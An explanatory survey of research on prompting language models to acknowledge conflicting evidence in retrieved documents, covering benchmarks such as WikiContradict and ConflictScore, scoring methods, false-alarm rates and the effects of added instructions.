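# Prompting language models to acknowledge conflicting evidence

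## Conflicting sources, ambiguous questions and what a model can do about them

Language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, often base their answers on web pages found through a search or files supplied by the user. These documents often disagree, and someone who sees only the answer can't tell unless the answer mentions it. Prompting a model to acknowledge conflicting evidence means wording its input so that its answer mentions such disagreements.

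*WikiContradict* (Hou, Pascale and colleagues, 2024) presents 253 questions, each with two passages that lead to different answers. The passages come from Wikipedia articles that editors had flagged as inconsistent. For example, one passage states that three of the Carthusian monks who make Chartreuse, a French herbal liqueur, know its secret recipe, while another puts the number at two.

Suppose a user asks how many monks know the recipe, and the model receives both passages. It can pick one number and answer "two". It can merge the passages into a claim that neither supports, for instance that three monks know the recipe and two of them make the liqueur. (A sample answer that Hou and colleagues wrote for their graders merges conflicting claims more crudely, saying that a woman is both 115 and 117 years old.) The model can also list both numbers without comment. Or it can acknowledge the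 conflict by saying that the passages disagree, one giving three and the other two. Listing both numbers is a weaker form of acknowledgement, since the user still has to work out that they can't both be right.

Without instructions to acknowledge conflicting evidence, models have mostly picked one answer. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfali and Östling (2025) hid three mutually exclusive statements in long documents and asked models about them. The models almost always gave a single answer, with no sign of doubt.

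Pieces of text in a model's input conflict when they support answers to the same question that cannot all be true. The Chartreuse conflict is explicit because the text gives the number as three in one place and two in another. An implicit conflict appears only after an inference. For example, one passage in *WikiContradict* gives the number of survivors of the liner Lusitania, while the other gives 1,959 people on board and 1,195 dead, so the reader has to subtract to get 764 survivors before noticing that the figures differ. Other cases need background knowledge. If one passage calls a biological group monotypic and another mentions differences "from species to species", only someone who knows the word "monotypic" will notice the conflict. About 36% of the 253 questions in *WikiContradict* involve an implicit conflict.

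A prompt is all the text that a model receives before it starts to write, including instructions, the question and any documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system first searches for documents that match the user's question and copies the best matches into the prompt. The model then writes its answer from them. The system's operator can change the rest of the prompt without retraining the model, which is a large part of why prompting is an appealing remedy.

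The simplest change is to add an instruction, such as one to point out any disagreement among the passages. Another is to add a demonstration, which is a worked example placed before the real question. For the Chartreuse question, a demonstration might contain two passages with different birth years for a composer, followed by an answer that gives both years and notes the disagreement. Prompting without demonstrations is called zero-shot, and prompting with a few is called few-shot. A chain-of-thought prompt has the model write intermediate steps before its answer. For the Chartreuse question, the model might note the number of monks in each passage and compare the two numbers before answering. Developers train reasoning models to write a long text of this kind before every answer without being asked.

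### Three situations that look alike

The Chartreuse passages are both in the prompt and contradict each other. A different problem is a source that contradicts what the model learned in training. In May 2024 a search engine recommended putting glue in pizza sauce and eating a rock every day. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, trace the advice to a joke in a forum thread and a satirical article, both of which the search had retrieved. The answers were faithful to those pages but did not reflect what the model had presumably also learned in training, that glue is not food.

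To study this, Pham Van and Tran took questions, supplied the facts needed to answer them, and in some versions replaced the right answer with a wrong one. One altered version listed George Washington among the children of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. When they had a model reason at length about those facts, it named two of Kuti's actual children and attributed Washington's inclusion to an error in the data. Models that were simply asked for an answer rarely gave the right one, even on questions they had answered correctly without documents. On altered versions of those questions, the open model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B was right only 8% of the time and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B 12%, although the prompt allowed both to use their own knowledge. Relying on memory alone would not have solved the problem, because without documents the Qwen model was wrong about as often as it was right.

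Only one side of such a disagreement is in the input, so it is not a conflict in the sense above, and an instruction to compare the passages does not cover it. It is also harder for the user to check, because nobody can open what a model learned in training and read it, as they could with two contradictory web pages.

In the remaining situation, every source may be correct because the question is ambiguous. An ambiguous question has more than one reasonable reading, each with its own answer. For example, the answer to "Who has the biggest airport?" is Saudi Arabia by land area (King Fahd International) and the United States by passengers (Atlanta). Acknowledgement here means telling the user that the question is ambiguous.

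Ambiguity and conflict are easy to confuse when a model receives only short excerpts. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for "When did Toyota first come?" whose result snippets mention 1933, 1937, 1955 and other years. The full articles show that the years belong to different events, such as the founding of different divisions and the release of the first cars. A model that saw only the snippets could understandably report a contradiction, but it would be wrong.

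### Why the sources differ, and what each case calls for

Cattan and colleagues at Google Research argue that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. They collected 458 search queries with about nine results each. Two annotators with training in linguistics sorted every query into one of five categories and resolved their disagreements, and a third reviewed their labels. Each category has an expected response, modelled on how a person would typically handle the case.

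| Category | Example | Expected response | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | When did the Titanic set sail? ("10 April 1912" and "April 1912") | One direct answer, with no alternatives and no hedging | 161 |
| Complementary information | Is public transportation faster than driving in cities? (it depends on the city) | Combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate | 115 |
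| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Make the disagreement plain and summarise the views neutrally | 115 |
| Outdated information | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? (35, 37 and 38, depending on the date) | Give the most recent figure; mentioning older ones is optional | 62 |
| Misinformation | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? (4 April 2017; one source has 30 May) | Give the correct date and disregard the wrong source | 5 |

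Cattan and colleagues class ambiguous questions under complementary information. They wanted one approach for all their categories, so they chose a combined answer rather than having the system ask the user which reading they meant. To separate complementary information from conflicting opinions, annotators had to consider whether one person could reasonably agree with every source. One person can accept that the bus is faster in some cities and the car in others, but not that fasting both is and is not advisable for the same patient.

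Conflicts also need to be distinguished from mere differences in detail, and others have drawn the line in much the same place. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) instructs an AI evaluator to count direct contradictions on a core fact, significantly different numbers and clearly opposing conclusions as conflicts. It excludes different phrasings of the same fact, extra detail and compatible additions.

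The expected response centres on the disagreement only when the question is contested. For other questions, reporting a conflict can be a mistake. A model that treated "10 April 1912" and "April 1912" as conflicting would raise a false alarm, a report of a conflict where there is none, and leave the user unsure about a settled date. Outdated figures can lead to a subtler version of the same error. When asked how many people had been on the International Space Station, one model presented 258 visitors as of May 2022 and "over 260" from other sources as if the sources disagreed. Cattan and colleagues rejected that answer and accepted one that gave 279 as of March 2024 and labelled the smaller numbers as older.

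The *Prison Break* query produced a merged answer. A model wrote that the season premiered on 4 April and was released on 30 May, which sounds fine until one asks what the difference is supposed to be. (30 May was the date of the last episode, which may be how the mistake arose.)

In 2025, Cattan and colleagues examined 40 faulty answers from their best-performing model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode. On settled questions and on outdated information, it often expressed needless uncertainty or mentioned several possible answers. On contested topics, it gave only one viewpoint or leaned heavily towards one. A blanket instruction to report disagreement would therefore push answers in the right direction on contested topics but in the wrong direction on the other questions.

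The two numbers in the Chartreuse example may come from different years. *Our Endangered Liquors* (2020), a post on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money, quotes a press article that dates both. In 1984 a president of the company that sells the liqueur told *The New Yorker* that three of the brothers knew the recipe, and by 2020 the number had fallen to two. If the Wikipedia passages reflect that change, the conflict comes from outdated information and the best answer is "two", perhaps with a note that it used to be three. Hou and colleagues treat the two passages as equally credible and give "two" only partial credit.

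Both standards are defensible, and which one fits depends on whether the model has any grounds for preferring one source. It has none when given two undated passages from the same encyclopedia, so the honest response is to report that they disagree. Publication dates may well give it enough information to choose between them.

To choose, the model must work out which kind of disagreement it faces, and models have been only moderately good at that. The best one that Cattan and colleagues tested named the right category for 65% of queries. When they supplied the correct category in the prompt, the share of expected responses rose by 24 points on average. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, repeated the classification test on 406 of the queries. The newer Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 70%, against 61% for the older model in their rerun. They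 also tested a set of specialised classifiers, which scored between 50% and 67%. Publication dates had no measurable effect on the classifiers' choices, although dates can matter a great deal. Apart from these classifiers, they tried only Google's fast, low-cost Flash models, so the largest models of late 2026 may do better.

Under the rule for misinformation, a model drops a false source without comment, which serves the user well only if the model has identified the false source correctly. Otherwise the user gets the wrong date and no hint that another exists. Noticing a disagreement is also easier than settling it, at least where a document contradicts the model's training. Pham Van and Tran measured how far the supplied text shifted a model's predictions about the first word of its answer. The shift was larger when the text was wrong, but among the wrong texts it was practically the same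 whether or not the model's own answer was right, so it did not indicate which side to believe. The dataset has only five real cases of misinformation among its 458 queries, too few to show how often the silent approach would mislead users.

### How often search results conflict

In *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024) measured how often ordinary search results conflict. They took 1,510 questions that an earlier dataset had labelled as unambiguous, ran each through Google and kept up to ten results. An annotator considered each result as if it were the only source available and noted the answer it supported. If any two of those answers differed, the question counted as having conflicting contexts. About 25% of the questions in the resulting dataset, QACC, met this criterion, with rates between 19% and 29% in its three portions.

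That figure is better evidence than most, because nobody planted the contradictions. It is probably somewhat too high as a measure of strict conflict, because the rule counts any difference between answers, including answers that could all be true. The highest rates came from "why" questions (40%) and "how" questions (39%), where two sources can easily give different but compatible explanations. Some questions labelled "unambiguous" may also be ambiguous. For example, Google gave 2003, 2011 and the end of the 2010s as the release date of Kendrick Lamar's first album, and some of that spread could come from different ideas of what counts as a first album. Each question had a single annotator, but when the researchers labelled 20 of the questions themselves, they agreed closely with the annotators.

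Conflicts were more common among the 458 queries of Cattan and colleagues. For 182 of them, or 40%, the sources gave answers that could not all be true. But the team deliberately drew on collections of questions that tend to produce conflicts, so the 40% figure does not show how often conflicts occur in everyday searches.

Liu and colleagues also asked their annotators which answer they believed, and why. The most common reason was that most of the results supported it. Annotators also often cited trust in the source and common sense, and less often recency. Choosing the answer with the most support fails when old pages outnumber new ones, or when several sites have copied the same mistake.

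## How acknowledgement of a conflict is measured

To find out whether a prompt makes a model acknowledge conflicts, researchers score its answers, often hundreds or thousands of them. Their methods range from searching each answer for certain words to having two people read it, and the same answer can score well on one and badly on another. In an invented example, a user asks when the Marlow Street library opened. Document A gives 1931, Document B gives 1934, and the model has no reason to trust one more than the other. A good answer would be "Document A gives 1931, but Document B gives 1934."

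### Searching the answer for words

String matching, in which a program checks whether the expected words appear in the answer, takes the fewest resources. *Adaptive Question Answering* (Shaier, Kobren and Ogren, 2024) defines two scores of this kind. The first, accuracy at K, is 1 if at least K of the correct answers appear and 0 otherwise. For the library, "It opened in 1931" scores 1 at K = 1 and 0 at K = 2, while the good answer scores 1 at both.

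"It opened in 1931 and 1934" also scores 1 at both, although it can't be true. So does "It opened in 1934, not 1931", which dismisses one of the documents. The program checks only for the two years, so any response containing both years scores 1, whether or not it mentions that the documents disagree.

The second score, citation accuracy, is the share of correct answers that the model attributes to the right source. A model that correctly attributes 1931 to Document A but wrongly attributes 1934 to Document C scores 0.5. This score comes closer to measuring acknowledgement, since the user at least learns that different documents gave different years. But the program searches for a fixed phrase, "According to Document A the answer is 1931", so the good answer above would score 0. On one set of ambiguous questions, all five models that Shaier and colleagues tested scored 0 without demonstrations.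 The models gave no citations, which is unsurprising because the prompt contained only the question and the documents.

An answer in exactly the right format can still leave out the main point. One sample question asks who played Warden Hodges in *Dad's Army*. After seeing demonstrations, a model attributed "Bill Pertwee" to one document and "Martin Savage" to the other. The question is ambiguous because Pertwee played the part in the television series and Savage in the 2016 film, but the answer doesn't mention this ambiguity.

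*Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) still uses string matching, after converting everything to lower case, removing punctuation and allowing for alternative names. Hedged answers need extra rules.

The choice of test questions matters as much as the scoring. Every question that Shaier and colleagues used has at least two conflicting answers, so a model that had learned to always give two answers would do well on such a test. It would also give two answers to questions that have only one, such as when the Titanic set sail.

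### One-word labels and false alarms

Another way to make scoring easy is to restrict what the model may write. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) instructs the model to answer "conflict" if the documents contain conflicting information or multiple answers. The test has 1,500 questions with contradictory documents. A language model created the contradictions by rewriting existing passages to support a different answer, and three people checked each result. In one case, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in one document and William Shakespeare in another. A response counts as right if it contains the word "conflict" or, under a looser rule, one of several similar phrases. The choice made little difference for most models. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a new model, still includes this test and relates it to finding contradictions in legal material.

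For the library question, the perfect response is the single word "conflict", without either year. The label therefore measures whether a model can detect a conflict when told to look for one, not how it would write an answer for a user. The instruction also covers "multiple answers", so an ambiguous question with several correct answers gets the same label as a real contradiction.

Labels can also fail to distinguish recognizing a conflict from being uncertain for another reason. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) has models judge a hypothesis as true, false or uncertain, and reserves "uncertain" for conflicting evidence. Its example hypothesis is that the Czech choral conductor Miroslav Venhoda loved music. One piece of evidence is that people who write instructional books on music are often enthusiastic about it. Another is that a scholar of chant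 may have historical or religious motives instead. Because both can be true, a model could reasonably answer "uncertain" without finding any contradiction, and it would get full credit.

A model that always responded "conflict" would score 100% on contradictory documents. To catch this, researchers also test the model with the same instruction on documents that agree, and measure the percentage of cases in which it reports a conflict, called the false-alarm rate. For example, if Document B also gave 1931, the correct response would be "1931", and "conflict" would be a false alarm.

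Ming and colleagues added the conflict instruction to questions whose documents agreed. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o, both 2024 models. The drop suggests false alarms but doesn't measure them exactly, because an extra instruction can also cause other mistakes.

For a more direct measure, Hou and colleagues took 48 pairs of contradictory Wikipedia passages, edited a copy of each pair to remove the contradiction, and asked models whether the passages contained a conflict that could change the answer.

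| Model | Contradictory pairs: conflict correctly identified | Edited pairs: correctly called conflict-free |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 90% | 44% |
| Llama-3-70B | 77% | 48% |
| Llama-2-70B | 77% | 13% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4% | 83% |

The table shows why a model's scores on the contradictory and edited pairs should be read together, though the models are old and the sample is small. GPT-4 did very well on the contradictory pairs, but it tended to find conflicts everywhere, sometimes inventing a reason why two consistent passages disagreed. Mixtral did very well on the edited pairs because it hardly found any conflicts.

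The wording of the yes-or-no question also matters. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) asks only whether a set of documents contains conflicting information. If the two library documents agreed on the year but named different architects, the correct answer would be "yes", even though a user who just wanted the year wouldn't need the warning.

*Cherry-pick Override* (2026) sets two conditions that a yes-or-no question must meet before its results count. Each model had to answer "yes" in at least 70% of the cases where it had already reported a conflict, and in fewer than 50% of the cases where the evidence pointed one way and the model had judged it correctly. Two of the four models failed the first condition, so the paper treats their results as descriptive only.

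### Human grading

Having people judge freely written responses avoids most of these problems. Graders in the study by Hou and colleagues used three grades. A correct response contains both conflicting answers, indicates that they contradict each other and shows no preference. A partially correct response contains only one of the answers, or contains both but favours one. An incorrect response contains neither, or merges the two as if both could be true.

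On this scale, "Document A gives 1931, but Document B gives 1934" is correct. "It opened in 1931" and "It opened in 1934, although Document A gives 1931" are both partially correct. "It opened in 1931 and 1934" is incorrect, so merging the two years ranks below leaving one out. That seems right, because the library may well have opened in 1931 but can't have opened in both years.

The top grade is a little generous. In the sample gradings, an answer of the form "either 1931 or 1934" counts as correct, although a user could take it to mean that nobody recorded the exact year. The graders also ignored invented details that did not contradict the main answer.

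Two of the researchers graded each of 1,375 responses. They report their agreement as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For answers based on two contradictory passages, with no instruction about conflicts, kappa was 0.67, which is decent but far from perfect, even though the graders had helped write the questions. They later dropped 7 of the 55 questions because the inconsistency was not clear enough.

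### Language models as judges

Human grading is slow, so most recent studies leave it to a language model. This judge receives the question, the expected answers, the response and grading instructions, usually with a few graded examples. Hou and colleagues compared several judges' grades with human grades on 240 responses. GPT-4 matched the human grade 87% of the time, Llama-3-70B 85% and Mixtral-8x7B 26%.

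A judge that graded all of those responses as partially correct would have agreed with people about 70% of the time, because that is how often people chose that grade. The figure of 85% is therefore less impressive than it sounds. When Llama-3-70B graded a response as correct, people agreed in 73% of cases.

The judge's errors also favoured Mistral-7B. It marked 40% of that model's answers correct, while human graders marked 21% correct. For the other four models, the two figures were within about two percentage points of each other. Mistral-7B often gave both answers and then tried to reconcile them, which the judge wrongly counted as acknowledging the conflict. When Hou and colleagues used the same judge on all 253 questions, it ranked Mistral-7B first, ahead of Llama-3-70B, although human graders had marked Llama-3-70B correct twice as often as Mistral-7B.

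Cattan and colleagues gave their judge separate instructions for each of their five categories, with two or three good and bad examples. The judge checks whether a response matches the behaviour expected for its category, and its verdicts matched human judgments on 89 of 100 examples. Needless hedging counts as an error on queries without a conflict, so the measure also penalises false alarms. One drawback is that the judge needs each query's category as input.

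Their results also show that the usual measures of quality miss many errors in how models handle disagreement. With a plain prompt, the 2024 and 2025 models they tested included the right answer in 87% to 92% of responses to questions that had one, and 90% to 99% of their factual sentences were grounded (supported by the documents). Only 59% to 68% of the responses handled the disagreement, or the lack of one, as expected.

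Agreement between a judge and human raters helps validate a measure of acknowledgement only if acknowledgement is what they rated. The judge in *ConflictRAG* (2026) agreed with people on 85% of 200 samples, with a kappa of 0.74, but they were rating whether answers were factually correct. That agreement is little evidence that the judge's transparency scores, from 1 to 5, are reliable. *EvidentialRAG* (2026) has its judge record conflict recognition as a separate yes-or-no item, and two people labelled the same item to check the judge.

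A judge can agree well with human graders overall and still have a bias that affects a particular comparison. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) tested whether models describe data less faithfully when the data are false. The penalty for false data was 0.049 points, about one percent of the scale, according to one judge, and 0.177 points according to another that graded the same texts. The second judge was within one point of the human grade for 81% of scores, so its overall agreement did not reveal the bias. The same could happen when researchers compare prompts. An instruction to mention disagreement will probably add many phrases such as "sources differ" to answers, and a judge that favors those phrases will make the instruction look more effective than it is.

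Judges can also grade the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave models documents that contradicted what the models had learned in training. They scored the reasoning and the answer separately, because many users see only the answer. For comparison, they also gave the models documents built around the correct answer. The judge still occasionally found a report of a conflict. Some of these reports may have been accurate, since a language model had written the documents and may have added errors.

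### ConflictScore

A long answer may acknowledge one disagreement and ignore three others, which a single grade can't show. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, therefore score each claim separately. A language model first splits the response into individual claims. It then compares every claim with every document and labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. A claim is conflicted if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Two scores follow from the labels:

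- ConflictScore-Count (CS-C) = conflicted claims ÷ all claims
- ConflictScore-Ratio (CS-R) = the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

Lower scores are better for both CS-C and CS-R. In Liu and colleagues' main example, four of a response's six claims are conflicted, so its CS-C is 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Its CS-R is 0.38. FActScore, an older measure that treats all the documents as one source, would give this response a perfect score because at least one document supports each claim.

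The scoring has a special rule meant to reward acknowledgement. A document counts as supporting a claim even if it supports only part of it. For example, if the claim is "The library opened in 1931 or 1934, depending on the source", Document A supports one part and Document B supports the other. Neither contradicts the claim, so both scores are 0. The next table applies the rules to several answers about the library. It treats each answer as one claim, except the one that names both documents, which a model would probably split in two.

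| Answer | Human grade | CS-C | CS-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1931 or 1934, depending on the source. | Correct | 0 | 0 |
| Document A gives 1931, but Document B gives 1934. | Correct | 1 | 0.5 |
| It opened in 1931. | Partially correct | 1 | 0.5 |
| It opened in 1931 and 1934. | Incorrect | 0 | 0 |
| It opened in the 1930s. | Incorrect | 0 | 0 |
| It opened in 1950. | Incorrect | 0 | 1 |

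The answer that names both documents scores as badly as the one that ignores Document B, because a model first splits it into two claims. Each claim gives a single year, which one document supports and the other contradicts. Liu and colleagues suspect that this splitting is one reason why more detailed instructions to attribute claims did not reliably improve scores. They suggest having a model merge related statements into one qualified claim before scoring.

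At the other end, vague answers do very well. "It opened in the 1930s" gets a perfect score because it hides the disagreement. The merged answer gets one too, because each document supports part of it. CS-C even gives 1950 a perfect score, because a claim that no document supports doesn't count as conflicted. CS-R catches this error but favours the majority. In another example from the paper, a response claims that version 6 of the internet protocol is not fundamentally more secure than version 4. One document supports this and five contradict it, so CS-R is 5 ÷ 6, or 0.83. The opposite claim would have scored 1 ÷ 6, or 0.17, even though it leaves out the disagreement just as completely. Neither score accounts for how reliable the documents are.

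To test the labelling, Liu and colleagues built ConflictBench from five existing datasets. Each of its 2,293 items consists of a claim and a set of documents, and the task is to decide whether the claim is conflicted. The claim is conflicted in 1,280 items and not in the other 1,013. The conflicts come from controversial questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, ambiguous questions about people or places that share a name, and passages altered to give a wrong answer. Gemini 3.5 Flash was right on 93.5% of the items. It found 90% of the conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in 2.3% of the items without one. GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both right on about 93%.

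The false-alarm rate is low in large part because of how the items were made. In four of the five datasets, an item without a conflict pairs the claim with one supporting document and two random documents from other questions. It is easy to tell that an unrelated document doesn't contradict the claim. The controversial questions come with real web pages on the same topic, and the false-alarm rate on these was 16% for Gemini, 14% for GPT-5.4-mini and 29% for Claude Haiku 4.5. These rates are based on only 79 items, labelled by two older language models, but they are probably a better guide to how often false alarms would occur with search results.

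Liu and colleagues examined 50 of Gemini's roughly 150 apparent errors and concluded that in 28 of them the dataset's label was wrong, for instance because the answer had changed over time. The true accuracy may therefore be higher than 93.5%. But they checked only cases where the model and the label disagreed, so they would have missed wrong labels that the model matched. In 11 other cases a document contradicted itself. For example, one page first suggested that cats can read human emotions but ended by saying there was no evidence that they can read our thoughts or emotions. Altered passages also caused problems. One places Brownsea Island "in Christine Ohuruogu" because the British sprinter's name had replaced Poole Harbour.

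The method is also slow because it needs a label for each pair of claim and document, so a response with six claims and ten documents needs 60 labels. Labelling all documents at once is faster but often less accurate, since models tend to merge or overlook contradictory details in long inputs, which is the same failure the score is supposed to detect.

ConflictBench supplies the individual claims, so it does not test the step that splits a response into claims, which is where the answer naming both documents failed. Liu and colleagues also did not check whether people who read whole responses would rank them as ConflictScore does.

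## Telling the model to report conflicts

The simplest way to make a model acknowledge conflicts is to add an instruction to the prompt, without demonstrations. Hou and colleagues tested this in 2024 using contradictory Wikipedia passages from *WikiContradict*. The models they tested are now outdated, but the experiment is still useful because people graded the models' answers to the same questions with and without the instruction in the prompt.

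### One added sentence

To build *WikiContradict*, Hou and colleagues checked 261 tags that Wikipedia editors had placed on articles they considered inconsistent, searching the article's edit history for the editor's objection when necessary. They judged 130 of the tags valid and wrote 253 questions about the passages those tags referred to.

Five models each answered 48 of the questions twice, once with each of two prompts. One prompt asked only for an answer based on the two passages. The other asked for a short answer reflecting "the comprehensive view of the context, even if the answer contains contradictory information". The table gives the share of answers that human graders rated "correct", the top grade.

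| Model | All conflicts: without → with instruction | Explicit conflicts | Implicit conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2.1% → 20.8% | 3.3% → 26.7% | 0% → 11.8% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 4.2% → 14.6% | 3.3% → 16.7% | 5.9% → 11.8% |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.2% → 22.9% | 3.3% → 26.7% | 5.9% → 17.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 10.4% → 43.8% | 13.3% → 60.0% | 5.9% → 17.6% |
| GPT-4 | 6.3% → 10.4% | 3.3% → 10.0% | 11.8% → 11.8% |

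Every model did better with the instruction, but none got half of the questions right. Without the instruction, 81% to 94% of each model's answers were only partially correct, typically because the model relied on one passage and ignored the other.

Llama-3-70B went from 5 correct answers to 21. Of the 16 additional correct answers, 14 were on explicit conflicts, while on implicit conflicts it went from one correct answer to three. The smaller gain makes sense because the instruction covers what to do with a contradiction but not how to find one. In the Lusitania example, a model that doesn't subtract the number of dead from the number of people on board won't find the conflict.

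GPT-4 went from three correct answers to five, which could easily be luck. When Hou and colleagues kept the instruction but swapped the order of the two passages, Llama-3-70B's score rose from 43.8% to 54.2%, or five more questions. They concluded that order makes little difference. That is plausible, and if it's true, a change of five questions is roughly the size of the noise. Only one person graded each answer in this follow-up, which may have added to the noise. Llama-3-70B's gain of 16 questions from the instruction is well beyond that.

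The larger test on all 253 questions doesn't show how much the instruction helped, because it was never run without the instruction. With a language model as the judge, Llama-3-70B scored 46% and GPT-4 15%, so the gap between the two models was not specific to the 48 questions. Llama-3-70B again did much better on explicit conflicts (56%) than on implicit ones (28%).

Hou and colleagues call GPT-4 "stubborn" and suspect that it benefited so little because it relied on what it had learned in training. Their evidence is thin. When they supplied only one of the two passages, GPT-4 gave that passage's answer 98% of the time for one passage and 88% for the other, where the best models reached 93%. The wording of the instruction may be part of the explanation. It calls for a "short" and "concise" answer, and it allows contradictory information without telling the model to point out the contradiction.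 A model that prioritizes brevity could reasonably reply with a single number.

### Asking for a check instead of an answer

When Hou and colleagues asked GPT-4 directly about conflicts in the detection test described earlier, it identified 90% of them, and 76% of the implicit ones. Difficulty finding the conflicts therefore does not explain its failure. Asking it to check for conflicts revealed far more of them than asking for an answer, even an answer that may contain contradictions.

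The direct question also produced the many false alarms reported above. On the edited, conflict-free pairs, graders marked 44% of GPT-4's replies as correct, 15% as partially correct and 42% as wrong. But when GPT-4 answered the actual question from the same pairs, with the instruction about contradictory information still in the prompt, it was right 88% of the time. So it seems that the direct question itself led GPT-4 to look for a disagreement until it found something, while the instruction did little harm when the passages agreed.

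Suppose that a quarter of all questions have conflicting sources, about the share in the QACC search results. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-4 would correctly report about 224 of the 250 conflicts. It would also raise about 313 false alarms on the other 750, even counting only the replies marked wrong, so more than half of its warnings would be mistaken.

This calculation is rough. The 44% rate was measured on only 48 pairs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 58%. The pairs are also harder than usual because each is an edited version of a real contradiction, and so looks more like a conflict than two agreeing search results usually do.

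Newer models have done much better on a similar check, though in a different field. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) made 108 contradictory versions of 91 short descriptions of taxpayers by inserting a sentence that negates a stated fact. In one, Alice and Bob file their taxes jointly in 2017, and in the next sentence they file separately.

Six models first had to calculate the tax, or return nothing if the facts did not determine it. On the original cases, four of them gave close to the right amount 89% to 97% of the time. On the contradictory versions, these four returned nothing at most 15% of the time, and 63% to 76% of the time they gave the amount that was right for the original case without indicating a problem.

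In a separate request, Sadowski and Chudziak then asked the same models to check the facts and label each case as no problem, missing fact or contradiction. The six models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled 68% to 83% of the contradictory cases as contradictions, and at most 5.5% of the original ones. GPT-5 mini, for example, calculated $6,621 for Alice despite the contradiction, but named the two incompatible sentences when asked to check the same text.

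The choice of labels may partly explain the low false-alarm rate. On average, the models labelled 80% of the original cases as missing a fact, often defensibly, since the descriptions leave out details such as age that a strict reader might want. If the models had been able to answer only "yes" or "no", they might have labelled some of these cases as contradictory, as perhaps happened with GPT-4. A system that warned users about missing facts as well as contradictions would have warned them about more than four in five sound cases.

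Subtler conflicts were again harder to find. The four models that were good at the calculation caught at least 95% of contradictions about joint or separate filing, but only 30% to 59% of those about dependants. In the dependant cases, one sentence mentions a child and another says that there are no dependants. Both can be true, since a child counts as a dependant only under certain conditions, so the models were probably right not to report some of these as conflicts.

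An operator can combine the two requests by running the check alongside the calculation and withholding the amount if the check finds a contradiction. This withheld 70% to 83% of the answers to contradictory cases and lowered accuracy on the original ones by at most about five points. Running the calculation three times and looking for differences flagged far fewer contradictions, 11% to 35% for the four stronger models. Withholding an answer does not itself acknowledge the conflict, but the system could also show the user what the check found.

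The same gap appears when two instructions contradict each other. In *Silent Arbitration* (2026), models acknowledged that two assigned personas were incompatible in 72% of responses when asked directly, and in 22% when carrying out a task.

### Stronger wording

If one vague sentence helps a little, a firmer and more detailed instruction might help more. Liu and colleagues, who developed ConflictScore, tested this in 2026 with GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B. They took 100 controversial questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, each with web pages on both sides. Each model wrote a report of up to three paragraphs about the main subject of each question.

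The plain prompt did not mention disagreement. A "balanced" version told the model to be cautious, consider all perspectives and acknowledge potential conflicts. The "super-balanced" version gave the model a list of rules: to use phrases such as "some sources suggest", to make definite claims only where several documents consistently agree, to attribute information to its source and to acknowledge conflicting viewpoints.

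The table gives both ConflictScore measures, the share of conflicted claims (CS-C) and the average share of contradicting documents (CS-R). Lower is better.

| Model | Measure | Plain | Balanced | Super-balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | CS-C | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| | CS-R | 0.146 | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | CS-C | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| | CS-R | 0.152 | 0.145 | 0.146 |
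| Qwen3-32B | CS-C | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |
| | CS-R | 0.171 | 0.164 | 0.185 |

About half of all claims counted as conflicted with every prompt. The brief instruction lowered this share by one to two percentage points. The detailed rules did no better for the two GPT models, and Qwen3-32B's reports scored worse with them than with the plain prompt. With 100 reports per prompt, differences this small may be noise.

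ConflictScore may understate the benefit of the detailed rules. The rules require the model to attribute each view to its source, which tells the reader more about the disagreement. But Liu and colleagues suspect that ConflictScore penalises this by splitting a sentence with these attributions into two conflicted claims.

The detailed prompt also partly contradicts itself. It first describes the goal as synthesising the documents "while minimizing factual conflicts", and only its last rule asks for conflicting viewpoints. A model could minimise conflicts by leaving out the disputed points or playing down the disagreement.

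The task may also have left little room for improvement. The models had to write about infinite scrolling in general, and ten or so sentences on such a broad topic will contain many claims that some web page contradicts. Nobody scored a report written by a careful person, so it is unclear how low a good report could score. The modest gains therefore don't show that instructions fail to change what readers are told. Human graders could test this by comparing the reports side by side. So far, the paper's description of these results as suggestive seems right.

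### Feeding detected conflicts back

A general instruction leaves the model to find the conflicts. The alternative is to find them first and show them to the model. Liu and colleagues tried this on a two-option version of TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Each model received ten pages from a Google search and chose an option. The same model then applied ConflictScore to its answer, received the conflicting evidence and answered again. For comparison, they also tried just telling the model to pay attention to contradictions between the pages and choose the most reliable answer.

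| Model | Plain prompt | General instruction | Feedback on detected conflicts | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% | 37 of 50 | 5 of 171 |
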